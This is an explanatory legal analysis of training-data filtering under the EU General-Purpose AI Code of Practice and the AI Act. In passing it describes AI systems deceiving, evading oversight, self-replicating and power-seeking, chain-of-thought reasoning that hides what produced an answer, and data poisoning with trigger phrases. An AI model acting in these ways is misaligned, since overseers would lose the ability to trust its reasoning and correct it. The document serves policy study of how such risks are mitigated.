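# Training-data filtering in the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

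## What is the Code of Practice, and to whom does its safety chapter apply?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook for companies that develop large AI models and offer them in the European Union. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025 to help them comply with the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. The Code has three chapters, and the safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models. The chapter lists eight examples of safety measures for these models, the first of which is "filtering and cleaning training data". Training-data filtering means removing or altering selected material before a developer trains a model on it. The importance of this example depends first on which companies the chapter covers and what the law already requires of them.

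### General-purpose models and models with systemic risk

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) mostly regulates uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* page sorts these uses into four risk levels, from nine banned practices to uses of minimal or no risk. A general-purpose model is hard to assign to one level, because the same model can write poems in one product and screen job applicants in another. The Act therefore has separate rules for these models, and these rules apply to the provider, the company that develops the model and places it on the market.

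Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream systems or applications. The large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are standard examples. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before market release. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, a model probably counts if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, the usual unit of training compute) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

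Article 53 of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model about its abilities and limits, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless their model belongs to the Act's smaller class of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk.

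Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This threshold rises as the most advanced models improve. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that companies build on it.

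A model can enter this class in two ways under Article 51. Technical tools such as benchmarks may show that it has high-impact capabilities, or the Commission may decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Article 51(2) also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which is much easier to check than the capabilities themselves. That threshold is a hundred times the guidelines' figure for general-purpose models, and a computer performing a billion billion operations per second would take about 116 days to reach it. The total includes pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data.

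This count does not depend on what the training data contains. A developer that removes every text about dangerous pathogens from its data still crosses the threshold if it trains at that scale, and must then notify the Commission within two weeks. Article 52 allows the provider to argue that its model, because of its specific characteristics, exceptionally presents no systemic risk, but the burden of making that case is on the provider.

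Article 55(1) adds four duties for providers in this class:

- They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.
- They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including the sources of those risks.
- They must track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose models.
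- They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Training data do not appear in any of these four duties. The second is the most relevant to filtering because it covers risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use, and developers filter data during development.

These rules have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026).

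### Why a code exists and who wrote it

Article 55 requires a provider to "mitigate" systemic risks, but it does not list measures or set a test for when they suffice. In EU product law, technical standards normally supply that detail, but none exist yet for general-purpose models. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an explainer on the Future of Life Institute's website artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives August 2027 or later as their expected adoption date. In the meantime, providers can rely on codes of practice, which Article 56 directs the AI Office to encourage and facilitate.

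Thirteen independent experts, rather than the Commission, drafted the text, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers, smaller companies, academics, AI safety experts, rightsholders and civil society organisations. These figures come from the Commission's announcement, which the Portuguese trade agency Portugal Global reposted as *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The experts went through three drafts and missed the original date of May 2025, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. The final version came out about three weeks before the obligations began to apply.

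The Commission and the AI Board, in which the member states sit, have since confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for showing compliance with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can show compliance by adhering to the Code, while other companies must use other adequate means. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, there is no deadline for signing, a signatory may withdraw at any time, and a provider may opt out of individual chapters, though it then loses the benefit of the Code for the duties those chapters cover.

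### The three chapters

The first two chapters, on transparency and copyright, correspond to Article 53 and are meant for all providers of general-purpose models. The transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, in which the provider records details such as the model's architecture, intended uses, training data and energy consumption. The copyright chapter covers how providers collect material from the web, including respect for the machine-readable signals that website owners use to reserve their rights. Providers also remove some training material for copyright reasons, which is separate from filtering for safety.

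The Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55, so it is relevant only to the few providers whose models carry systemic risk. A provider that neither develops such a model nor intends to may still sign the chapter. The Commission then expects it to specify which of its models will follow the chapter's measures.

The chapter consists of ten commitments, each with numbered measures, and most of them describe steps in a cycle. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) summarises these steps. A signatory first writes a Framework, its standing document on how it assesses and mitigates systemic risk across its models. For each model, it then identifies the systemic risks, analyses them with model evaluations and risk modelling, and decides whether they are acceptable using predefined risk tiers and a safety margin for uncertainty. If a risk is unacceptable,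 the signatory adds mitigations and repeats the steps. Before release, it gives the AI Office a Model Report, which documents the process and its results for that model. Filtering belongs to Commitment 5, which covers safety mitigations that lower the risk from a model's behaviour or capabilities. Commitment 6 covers security mitigations, which protect the model against theft and leakage.

### The four specified systemic risks

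Signatories have to look for systemic risks of their own accord, but they cannot leave out four that Appendix 1.4 of the chapter specifies:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.** A model could enable attacks or accidents, for instance by making it much easier for a malicious person to design, acquire or use such a weapon, or by increasing the damage the weapon does.
- **Loss of control.** People could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The appendix names deception, evasion of oversight, self-replication and power-seeking among the possible origins.
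- **Cyber offence.** A model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure, for example by finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation.** A model could enable the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting of large populations or of people who take high-stakes decisions.

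The four risks differ in what a developer would have to change to reduce them. Biological and cyber risks depend heavily on what a model knows and can do. Loss of control depends both on a model's abilities and on its propensities, meaning how it tends to behave.

### Who has signed

On 1 August 2025, the day before the obligations began, the Commission announced the first signatories. Kroet (2025) reported in Euronews that there were about 26 companies. An earlier version of the Commission's page on the Code lists 28 signatories. The September 2026 version (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*) lists 21, with eight names removed and one, AI Studio Delta, added. The Commission gives no reasons for the changes on the page. None of the eight was a well-known model developer.

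The 21 signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Another company, Elon Musk's xAI, has signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright obligations.

The Commission publishes one list of signatories for the whole Code, and not all 22 companies on it have models under the safety chapter. The list includes firms such as LINAGORA and Pleias, whose published models are small. Among the signatories, the chapter probably matters in practice only to Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI, which train models at or near the largest scale.

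Meta is the best-known company to have refused to sign the Code. In July 2025 its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports his objections that the Code creates legal uncertainties for developers and contains measures that go far beyond the scope of the AI Act. Meta was still absent from the list of signatories in September 2026, although the European Commission lists it as a signatory of a separate code from that year on labelling AI-generated content. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed the general-purpose Code either. These absences matter for training-data filtering because Meta and several Chinese companies have released open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. Safeguards outside such a model, such as a filter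 on its answers, are easy to remove. Article 55 of the AI Act still applies to a company that has not signed if its model carries systemic risk and is on the EU market.

### Changes since July 2025

The text of the Code appears to be unchanged as of the end of 2026. The AI Office has said it will review the Code at least every two years, so the first review would be due by July 2027 if the period runs from publication. The Office would then send any new version to the signatories and invite them to sign again.

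The signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code coherently. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office explained how real-world use of a model can inform the risk assessment after release, according to the German trade article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. In October 2026 the EU's Publications Office issued the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of Commitment 8, which concerns who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The study combines a legal analysis with recommendations and a checklist, and it does not amend the Code. Neither the meeting's discussion nor the study settles anything about filtering.

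In an open letter of November 2026, three civil society organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, urged EU leaders to enforce the Code fully (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### How training-data filtering works

A developer who filters training data first decides what kind of material to keep out, then finds it automatically, because the collections are far too large for people to read. The simplest tool is a keyword list, which flags every document that contains certain terms. It is fast and needs little compute, but a list of pathogen names flags a veterinary textbook as readily as a recipe for a weapon. A classifier, a smaller model that scores each document for the unwanted content, takes context into account but needs more compute. Developers can combine the two by having the classifier judge only the documents that the keyword list flags. They then delete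 the documents identified as unwanted, or cut or rewrite passages in them. Developers can filter the data for pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it from the web, and acquires most of its general knowledge. They can also filter the data for fine-tuning, in which they train the model further on a smaller, more selected set of examples that shapes how it answers and acts. Some filters remove hazardous knowledge, such as methods for making a pathogen more transmissible, so that the model never learns it. Others remove material that teaches unwanted behaviour, such as sample conversations in which an assistant flatters or deceives its user. The first kind concerns what a model is able to do and the second its propensities, and a filter designed for one may not help with the other.

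## What does the Code say about filtering training data?

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, deals with the filtering of training data in a single line. The line is in Measure 5.1, the only measure under Commitment 5 of the Safety and Security chapter. This measure commits signatories to implementing "appropriate" safety mitigations and lists eight examples. The first is "filtering and cleaning training data", with the illustration of data that might lead to "undesirable model propensities such as unfaithful chain-of-thought traces". The chapter doesn't specify how to filter, how much data to remove or which risks to filter for, so the scope of the item depends on this line and the provisions around it.

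### The wording of the first example

The chapter's glossary doesn't define "filtering" or "cleaning". In everyday use, filtering means leaving out whole documents, and cleaning means correcting or trimming the ones that stay. For example, deleting a web page with a recipe for a nerve agent is filtering, while cutting the recipe out of a forum thread is closer to cleaning.

Developers also clean data for reasons unrelated to safety, for instance to remove duplicates, spam and leftover web code. This work probably does not count as a safety mitigation. Under recital (i) of the chapter, signatories interpret every measure in light of the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and the purpose of Commitment 5 is to keep that risk acceptable. A provider that removes duplicates to save compute would have to show that doing so affects systemic risk before listing it under Measure 5.1.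 Other techniques leave the material in the dataset and limit what the model learns from it. They do not remove or alter any data, so they fit the last of the eight examples, "other emerging safety mitigations", better than the first.

"Training data" almost certainly includes data for fine-tuning as well as pretraining. The glossary doesn't define the term, but under its opening rule the definitions in Article 3 of the AI Act take precedence. Article 3 defines training data as data for training an AI system by "fitting its learnable parameters", which are the numbers inside a model that both pretraining and fine-tuning adjust. This definition concerns AI systems, the products that companies build on models, whereas the chapter covers the models themselves. Still, the drafters offer no other meaning, and Commitment 5 applies "along the entire model lifecycle".

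The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) offers some support for a narrower reading of "training data". It lists "pre-training, training, and post-training" as separate phases of development and places fine-tuning in the last, so "training data" could exclude the data for fine-tuning. However, the final chapter does not repeat the list, and the illustration makes the narrow reading hard to defend.

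The drafters' example concerns a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. A chain of thought is unfaithful when it does not reflect what produced the answer. For example, a model might choose an option because a hint in the question pointed to it, then write out a calculation that never mentions the hint. Developers teach models to reason in writing largely after pretraining, so a rule limited to pretraining data would miss much of the material in the drafters' example.

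A trace is a piece of text and not a propensity, so "such as" in the Code's example could refer to either "propensities" or "data". The example therefore covers either any data that makes a model more likely to reason unfaithfully, or the unfaithful traces themselves, such as sample solutions whose written steps do not lead to the answer. The difference is small in practice, because a model that trains on such samples is likely to imitate them. The word "might" also allows a signatory to remove suspect data without first proving that it causes the behaviour.

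Appendix 1.3.2 lists ten model propensities, including misalignment with human intent, discriminatory bias, "power-seeking" and a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, such as to manipulate or deceive. Unfaithful reasoning is not among them, but the list is open-ended. The glossary's definition of deception is also wide enough to cover many cases of unfaithful reasoning, since it includes any model behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, whether or not the model aims to do so.

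The Code does not explain why it uses this example, but other parts of the chapter suggest a reason, since several of them rely on chains of thought as evidence. Under Measure 3.5, signatories give independent evaluators access to the chains of thought of their most capable model versions, where these exist. The same measure includes monitoring chains of thought that are hidden from outsiders. In the Model Report, a signatory may have to tell the AI Office that a model's reasoning has become harder for people to read. Chains of thought are less useful as evidence if they mislead the reader, so filtering out data that encourage unfaithful reasoning would protect a tool that signatories and evaluators need for assessing other risks. A later section covers the evidence on how often models reason unfaithfully and whether filtering helps.

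### Does the example cover hazardous knowledge?

The illustration is about behaviour, and a filter for unfaithful reasoning would leave texts on pathogens, toxins and explosives in the dataset. Much of the public discussion of filtering concerns such material, so it matters whether a signatory that removes weapons-related biology can rely on the first example.

A provider could argue that the Code's illustration of data filtering does not cover texts that might give a model dangerous capabilities, such as biology texts. The illustration mentions only "propensities", meaning how a model tends to behave, and the Code lists these separately from capabilities. Appendix 1.3.1 lists fourteen capabilities, including "capabilities to operate autonomously" and capabilities relating to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN), while Appendix 1.3.2 lists propensities. On this argument,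 the drafters could have mentioned capabilities in the illustration if they had meant to include biology texts.

The text does not support this conclusion. The words "filtering and cleaning training data" are unqualified. The words after "e.g." give one kind of data that a signatory might remove, and an example does not normally narrow the phrase it illustrates. The purpose of Commitment 5 also covers all the systemic risks that a signatory identifies, and CBRN risk is one of the four that every signatory must consider. Recital (i) calls for purposive interpretation, so it would be hard to defend a reading that excluded the most obvious use of filtering against CBRN risk.

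Measure 4.1 provides a further argument. To decide whether a risk is acceptable, signatories define tiers of systemic risk. They must base these tiers on model capabilities and may also include propensities. A filter that keeps a model from learning how to make a pathogen more dangerous lowers a capability that the signatory has to measure. It would be odd if the list of mitigations included filters that act on propensities, which are optional in the tiers, but excluded filters that act on capabilities, which are compulsory. The other examples in the list mostly concern a model's behaviour, access to it, or the tools and systems around it, and none expressly describes withholding knowledge from the model.

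The dispute would have little practical effect because the list is open, and its last item covers emerging mitigations that the drafters did not name. A signatory that removes hazardous biology could describe the measure under either the first example or the last item. The better reading is that the first example covers both kinds of filtering but illustrates only one.

The item also fits the other specified risks, though less consistently. For cyber offence, a developer might remove working exploit code, but the same code helps people who defend networks. For loss of control, it might remove stories or conversations in which an AI system evades oversight, which is close to the drafters' own example. For harmful manipulation, it might remove sample conversations in which an assistant pressures or misleads someone. Each risk would need a different filter, and success with one would not be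 evidence that the others work.

### Recital (f) and the cost to useful research

Recital (f), on innovation in AI safety and security, is the best evidence that the drafters had biology in mind. Samwald and colleagues write that advancing the state of the art includes developing targeted methods that address risks "while maintaining beneficial capabilities", and give the example of "mitigating biosecurity risks without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". Signatories also acknowledge that these methods take more technical effort and innovation than less targeted ones.

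A keyword filter that includes the name of a dangerous virus would also remove vaccine studies, public health guidance and much of the medical literature on the disease. A classifier can spare most of these, but the developer then has to define the hazardous content precisely, find or create examples to train the classifier, and check for both hazardous documents it misses and harmless ones it removes. The classifier is the kind of method that recital (f) encourages. The word "unduly" also allows some loss of biomedical ability where the reduction in risk justifies it.

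The recital offers limited guidance on filtering. It contains no reference to training data, and the same sentence also applies to a model that refuses dangerous questions while answering ordinary medical ones. Recitals help readers interpret the commitments but do not create new ones. Signatories also recognise in this recital that more efficient alternatives with equal or better safety outcomes merit consideration for wider adoption. A provider could thus cite recital (f) in favour of a narrow filter or a different mitigation.

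The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) dealt with lost benefits more directly than the final text. Measure 11.2 encouraged signatories to take into account "any benefits lost by the implementation of mitigations", and a note under CBRN risks said the entry was without prejudice to legitimate scientific research and beneficial applications. Neither passage is in the final chapter. The drafting principles in the second and third drafts included a forerunner of the general part of recital (f), on the value of innovation and less burdensome alternatives, but not its sentence on targeted methods. The drafters therefore replaced a general reminder about lost benefits with a more specific preference for precise methods, and moved it from a measure to a recital.

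### Other passages on training data

The phrase "training data" appears in three other places in the chapter, and none of them concerns filtering as a safety mitigation.

Under Measure 3.1, signatories gather information that is relevant to a systemic risk but not tied to a specific model. One suggested method is "reviews of training data (e.g. for indications of data poisoning or tampering)". Data poisoning means planting material in a dataset so that a model trained on it misbehaves, for instance when a certain phrase appears in its input. A dataset normally belongs to a particular training run, but several models may learn from the same collection of web pages, so a review can inform the assessment of all of them. A review only provides information, and a signatory that finds something suspicious must still decide what to do about it. A review could also measure how much hazardous material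 a dataset contains. This would be a sensible first step towards filtering, but the drafters do not give it as an example.

Under Appendix 4.4, signatories are to check training data "for indications of tampering" to reduce the risk of insiders sabotaging model training and use. Insiders here include AI models as well as people, since the glossary counts hostile operations by AI models among insider threats. This check has a firmer status than the first example in Measure 5.1, because Measure 6.2 requires a signatory that deviates from a listed security mitigation to implement an alternative that achieves the same objective. Models with capabilities inferior to those of at least one open-weight model are exempt from Commitment 6.

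Checking for tampering means looking for signs of interference, while filtering for safety means looking at the content and its likely effect on the model. A safety filter might remove a genuine virology paper from a reputable journal, even though the paper would pass a tampering check. A saboteur could also plant text that contains no hazardous knowledge. The two tasks overlap when planted material teaches a model to deceive or misbehave, because deleting it serves both purposes.

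Under the third passage, in Appendix 3.4, signatories provide their model evaluation teams with information that includes "relevant training data", as appropriate for the risk and the evaluation method. Appendix 3.5 extends this to independent external evaluators. The data help evaluators interpret results, for instance by showing whether a model has already seen the test questions. Access to the data could also help them judge a filter, but the appendix does not require filtering.

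Two more passages concern keeping material out of training, though neither uses the phrase "training data". Under Measure 3.5, signatories refrain from training their models on the inputs or outputs of external evaluators' test runs unless the evaluators expressly permit it. The glossary also lists preventing the use of test data in training among the ways to show that an evaluation is sound. One method it mentions is "respecting canary strings", unique codes that writers put in a document so that developers can find it and exclude it from training. Searching for these codes is technically a form of data filtering, but its purpose is to keep test results valid, and it may not make a model any less dangerous.

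### How the wording changed between drafts

The experts published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). This account of the November draft relies on the chairs' later description, not the draft's own wording. In that draft, Measure 12 covered both safety and security mitigations. Some respondents wanted more detail on which safety mitigations were required, so in December the chairs split the measure into two commitments and added the list of examples. "Filtering and cleaning training data" has been the first item on that list in every version since.

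| Version | Provision | Words that introduce the list | Filtering item | Number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Measure 11.1 | "encouraged to consider implementing" | No illustration | 6 |
| March 2025 | Measure II.6.1 | "shall, as necessary", followed by "such as" | No illustration | 7 |
| July 2025 | Measure 5.1 | "will implement", followed by "Examples" | Adds the illustration on propensities | 8 |

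In a note to the December draft, the chairs explained why they gave a list of options. They wrote that technical risk mitigation was still developing and had few established solutions known to work. They preferred to judge providers by outcomes, because a fixed set of mitigations might become outdated or even "actively counterproductive". The same draft attached numerical performance indicators to many measures, such as a target share of state-of-the-art evaluations, but not to safety mitigations. In March, the chairs removed such indicators from the whole Code. Neither draft therefore set a target for how much hazardous material a developer should remove or how accurate its filter should be.

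In March the wording changed from an encouragement to "shall", but the duty was to implement mitigations as necessary to reduce systemic risks to acceptable levels, and the list only gave examples. The chairs' summary of changes in the European Commission's third draft refers to "additional, optional safety mitigations". The next section covers what the final wording, which uses "will" and "Examples", means for a signatory that chooses not to filter.

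The July version made three changes that matter for filtering. The drafters added the illustration about propensities and unfaithful reasoning. They replaced the requirement that safety mitigations be proportionate and state-of-the-art with "appropriate", which the glossary defines. They also added to the measure a requirement that mitigations be sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as attempts to undo them by further training. The March draft mentioned robustness in the recitals and in the commitment on risk analysis, but not in the measures on safety mitigations.

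Unlike the drafts, the final chapter has no notes on changes, so it contains no official reason for the new illustration. Concern with chains of thought grew gradually during drafting. The December measure on monitoring after release did not mention them. Under the March draft, signatories would collect information on hidden chains of thought, and by July the subject appeared in several measures. The illustration probably came out of this wider concern. Nothing in the text suggests that the drafters meant to exclude the filtering of hazardous knowledge, which the unqualified wording of the two earlier drafts clearly covered.

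The drafters also dropped a passage that fit filtering well. In both the December and the March draft, the provisions on the Framework recognised that a provider might implement mitigations once a model reached a risk tier, or earlier, to prevent it from reaching the tier. Filtering before pretraining takes the second approach. Measure 1.1 of the final chapter refers only to the mitigations that signatories would need "once each systemic risk tier is reached". Early filtering still counts, since Commitment 5 covers the whole lifecycle and the Framework must also describe planned measures in general terms. But a developer that waits until a finished model reaches a tier would have to retrain the model to filter its pretraining data.

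## Is filtering a recommendation or an obligation?

The Code does not oblige signatories to filter training data. Under Measure 5.1 they "will implement safety mitigations that are appropriate", and filtering appears in a list that opens with "Examples of safety mitigations are" and has "and/or" before its last item. A signatory can use one of the eight examples, several of them, or a measure not on the list. Even "recommendation" is slightly too strong, since the Code does not favour filtering over the other examples. However, filtering can become compulsory for a particular model if the signatory wants to proceed with that model and has no other way to keep its systemic risks acceptable.

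### How two law firms read the list

Law firms' summaries of the Code differ on this point. A&O Shearman, in a summary of the final text, writes that signatories "must implement" measures to reduce systemic risks to acceptable levels, and that "such measures include filtering training data". BCLP describes filtering as one of several examples of mitigations "which may be appropriate".

BCLP's version is closer to the text. A&O Shearman's sentence is defensible in ordinary English, where "include" can introduce a few of the available options, but a client could easily conclude from it that every signatory has to filter. The word is also risky because the chapter's glossary defines "including" as introducing "a non-exhaustive set that is to be understood as the minimum required", and applies that definition to grammatical variations. If the drafters had written "safety mitigations, including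 filtering training data", filtering would be part of that minimum.

Measure 5.1 uses "including" to introduce robustness, not filtering. It requires mitigations to be appropriate, "including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", so a signatory cannot treat robustness as optional, whichever mitigations it chooses.

### How strongly the chapter words its lists

The drafters worded some of the chapter's many lists more strictly than others. The table runs roughly from the strictest wording to the loosest.

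| Wording | Where it appears | Effect on a signatory |
|---|---|---|
| "including" | Measure 5.1, on robustness | The item belongs to the minimum, so the signatory cannot leave it out. |
| Listed measures, with a duty to replace any that are missing | Measure 6.2 and Appendix 4, on security | The signatory implements the measure or an alternative that achieves the same objective. |
| "take into account" | Measure 3.5, on monitoring after release | The signatory has to consider the listed methods but may decide against them. |
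| "presumed to be fulfilled" | Measure 8.1, on responsibility for risk | The signatory may organise itself differently, but the listed arrangement normally counts as enough. |
| "Examples ... are" | Measure 5.1, on safety mitigations, with filtering first | The signatory has no duty to adopt or consider a particular item, and adopting one may not be enough. |

The Code's list of security mitigations is firmer than the list that includes filtering. The security list includes an internal registry of every device and location that holds a copy of the model's parameters, and a signatory without such a registry must find another way to account for all the copies. A signatory that does not filter has no such duty to match the effect of filtering. It only has to make sure that systemic risks are acceptable overall, which it may do with completely different measures.

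Measure 3.5 is weaker than the security rules but stronger than Measure 5.1. It requires signatories to take into account the methods it lists, which include user feedback and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find flaws). The drafters could have used the same wording for safety mitigations but did not, so a signatory can in principle comply with Measure 5.1 without considering filtering.

The presumption in Measure 8.1 helps signatories who follow the list, but there is no similar presumption for filtering. A developer could filter its data thoroughly and still fall short of Measure 5.1, for example because attackers can restore the missing knowledge or because the main risk is unrelated to the data it removed.

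These differences are probably deliberate. Many of the listed security measures, such as multi-factor authentication and background checks on staff, were established practice long before large AI models, whereas the chairs wrote in December 2024 that few safety mitigations were known to work.

### Is there an official reading of Commitment 5?

The AI Office does not appear to have published an interpretation of Commitment 5. The closest model is the European Commission's October 2026 study of Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The study uses the three usual methods of legal interpretation, which examine the ordinary meaning of the words (literal), the surrounding text and related law (systematic), and the purpose of the provision (teleological or purposive). It also considers general principles of EU law, in particular proportionality and *effet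 utile*, the principle that a provision should have practical effect.

Read literally, Measure 5.1 clearly does not require filtering, because it mentions filtering only as an example. The context supports this reading, since the drafters used stronger wording elsewhere in the chapter when they wanted a list to be binding.

The purposive reading is less straightforward, and recital (i) of the chapter gives it particular weight. Commitment 5 aims to keep systemic risks acceptable, and a signatory that adopted only one weak measure from the list would defeat that purpose. The principle of *effet utile* also counts against reading the open list as permission to do very little. Both arguments support a demanding standard for the mitigations as a whole, but they make filtering compulsory only where a signatory cannot meet that standard without it.

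*Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial website that reproduces the full text, carries two FAQs and an explainer in which the chairs and vice-chairs answer stakeholders' questions about parts of the Code. These show what the drafters meant, but the AI Office did not write them and they do not bind it. Under recital (i), however, signatories interpret the chapter in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act, so the Office could make filtering more or less important without changing the Code. The Signatory Taskforce would be an obvious place to discuss this.

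### Could "appropriate" come to mean filtering?

The case for an obligation begins with the word "appropriate", which Samwald and colleagues define as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A signatory may achieve that purpose through best practices, the state of the art, or more innovative methods that go beyond the state of the art.

The glossary defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best for assessing and mitigating systemic risks at a given time. It defines "state of the art" as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology" that goes beyond best practice.

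Both standards can change without any amendment to the Code. If large developers came to accept that removing weapons-related biology from pretraining data was the best protection against biological misuse, filtering would become best practice for that risk. The glossary does not specify how many providers must agree, but it counts all providers of models with systemic risk, so the practice of companies that have not signed, such as Meta, also matters. The state of the art may change faster because it also depends on research, so a convincing experiment could make filtering part of it before most developers had adopted the technique.

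Recital (a) makes these definitions more demanding. In it, signatories recognise that appropriate measures "will often require" them to adopt at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. A developer could hardly claim that refusal training alone conclusively ruled out the risk if testers still got dangerous answers out of the model. Measure 1.3 also requires signatories to keep the Framework "at least state-of-the-art", and the Framework describes the mitigations they would need at each risk tier. If filtering became part of the state of the art for biological risk, a Framework that omitted it would be harder to defend.

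The word "necessary" in the definition of "appropriate" limits what a signatory has to do, so it is hard to read the Code as a general obligation to filter. If strict access controls and data filtering would each make a risk acceptable on their own, neither is necessary, because the signatory could use the other. Filtering becomes necessary only when the alternatives would not make the risk acceptable.

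Several mitigations can be at the forefront of research at the same time, so a signatory that adopts the best available classifiers for its model's outputs could reasonably claim to have reached the state of the art.

Finally, the drafters explicitly asked for the state of the art where they wanted it. Measures 3.2 to 3.4 call for "at least state-of-the-art" model evaluations, risk modelling and risk estimation. Measure 5.1 calls only for appropriate mitigations, and the July text dropped the earlier requirement that they be state-of-the-art. Recital (a) restores part of this standard, but only as a recital and qualified by the word "often".

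### The bar on proceeding with unacceptable risk

Commitment 4 provides a better argument for an obligation, because it contains a prohibition. Under Measure 4.2, signatories may develop, release or use a model only if they have determined under Measure 4.1 that its systemic risks are acceptable.

For each systemic risk, the signatory defines measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached. It may add other measures, such as the model's propensities or risk estimates. It describes how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and explains why this approach ensures that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. For risks other than the four specified, it may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

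The signatory must also add a safety margin when it applies these criteria. The margin must account for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that the evaluations did not bring out everything it can do, or that the mitigations fail, for example by "being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted".

If a risk is unacceptable, the signatory must restrict the release or keep the model off the market as necessary, implement safety or security mitigations, and carry out another round of risk assessment before it proceeds. If the model is already available, the signatory may have to withdraw or recall it. According to an analysis of the Code in Verfassungsblog (2025), the provider has to mitigate the risk until the model meets the acceptance criteria.

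Suppose a signatory's model could, without safeguards, give a novice substantial help in producing a dangerous pathogen. The signatory trains the model to refuse such requests and adds a classifier that blocks dangerous answers. Testers find that a moderately skilled attacker can still get useful instructions from it. Once the signatory adds a safety margin for such circumvention, the biological risk is unacceptable, and it is not allowed to release the model as planned.

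At this point the signatory could improve the classifier, limit biological topics to vetted researchers, remove hazardous biology from the dataset and train a new model, or decide not to release the model. Filtering is compulsory only if the alternatives fail, or if the signatory's plans rule them out. For example, a developer that wants to publish the model's parameters cannot rely on a classifier that users can remove.

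Even then, the obligation is conditional, because the signatory can always avoid filtering by giving up the model, or at least the planned form of release. A company that has already spent hundreds of millions on training may feel little difference between this and an unconditional obligation.

The acceptance test is more relevant to filtering than the example suggests, because the duty to take measures also applies when it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the risks will soon become unacceptable. Signatories must also estimate in their Frameworks when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their existing models have reached. A signatory that expects the model it is about to train to cross a biological risk tier, and knows that its current safeguards would not be enough there, has good reason to decide on filtering before pretraining begins, since filtering afterwards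 would mean retraining. This is the closest the chapter comes to requiring an early decision about filtering, though the signatory could still decide to rely on something else.

The main weakness of this argument is that signatories write their own acceptance criteria. ALLAI's critical analysis, *GPAI Code of Practice*, objects that providers decide which systemic risks are acceptable and that the risk tiers are too open to interpretation. A developer with lenient tiers might never have to filter, while a more cautious competitor with a similar model would.

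The chapter limits this freedom. The tiers must be appropriate in the defined sense, and the signatory must justify its criteria. The margin must also reflect known weaknesses in the signatory's mitigations, so the signatory cannot simply assume that its model's refusals will hold. But none of these rules sets a numerical risk limit for all signatories.

### Limits on the argument for an obligation

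Recital (f) makes it difficult for any one technique to become compulsory because it leaves room for more efficient alternatives. For example, a signatory that preferred a new way of training models to resist misuse could cite the recital even if all its competitors filtered their data.

A signatory that uses an alternative to filtering would still have to demonstrate an equal or better safety outcome, which is difficult. Ideally, it would compare its model with a filtered version of the same model, but that would mean training a second one. In practice, it would probably use smaller models or published research, and the AI Office would have to judge how far those results apply to a much larger model. The recital helps a signatory that has good evidence for its alternative, but gives little support to one that rejects filtering only because it is expensive.

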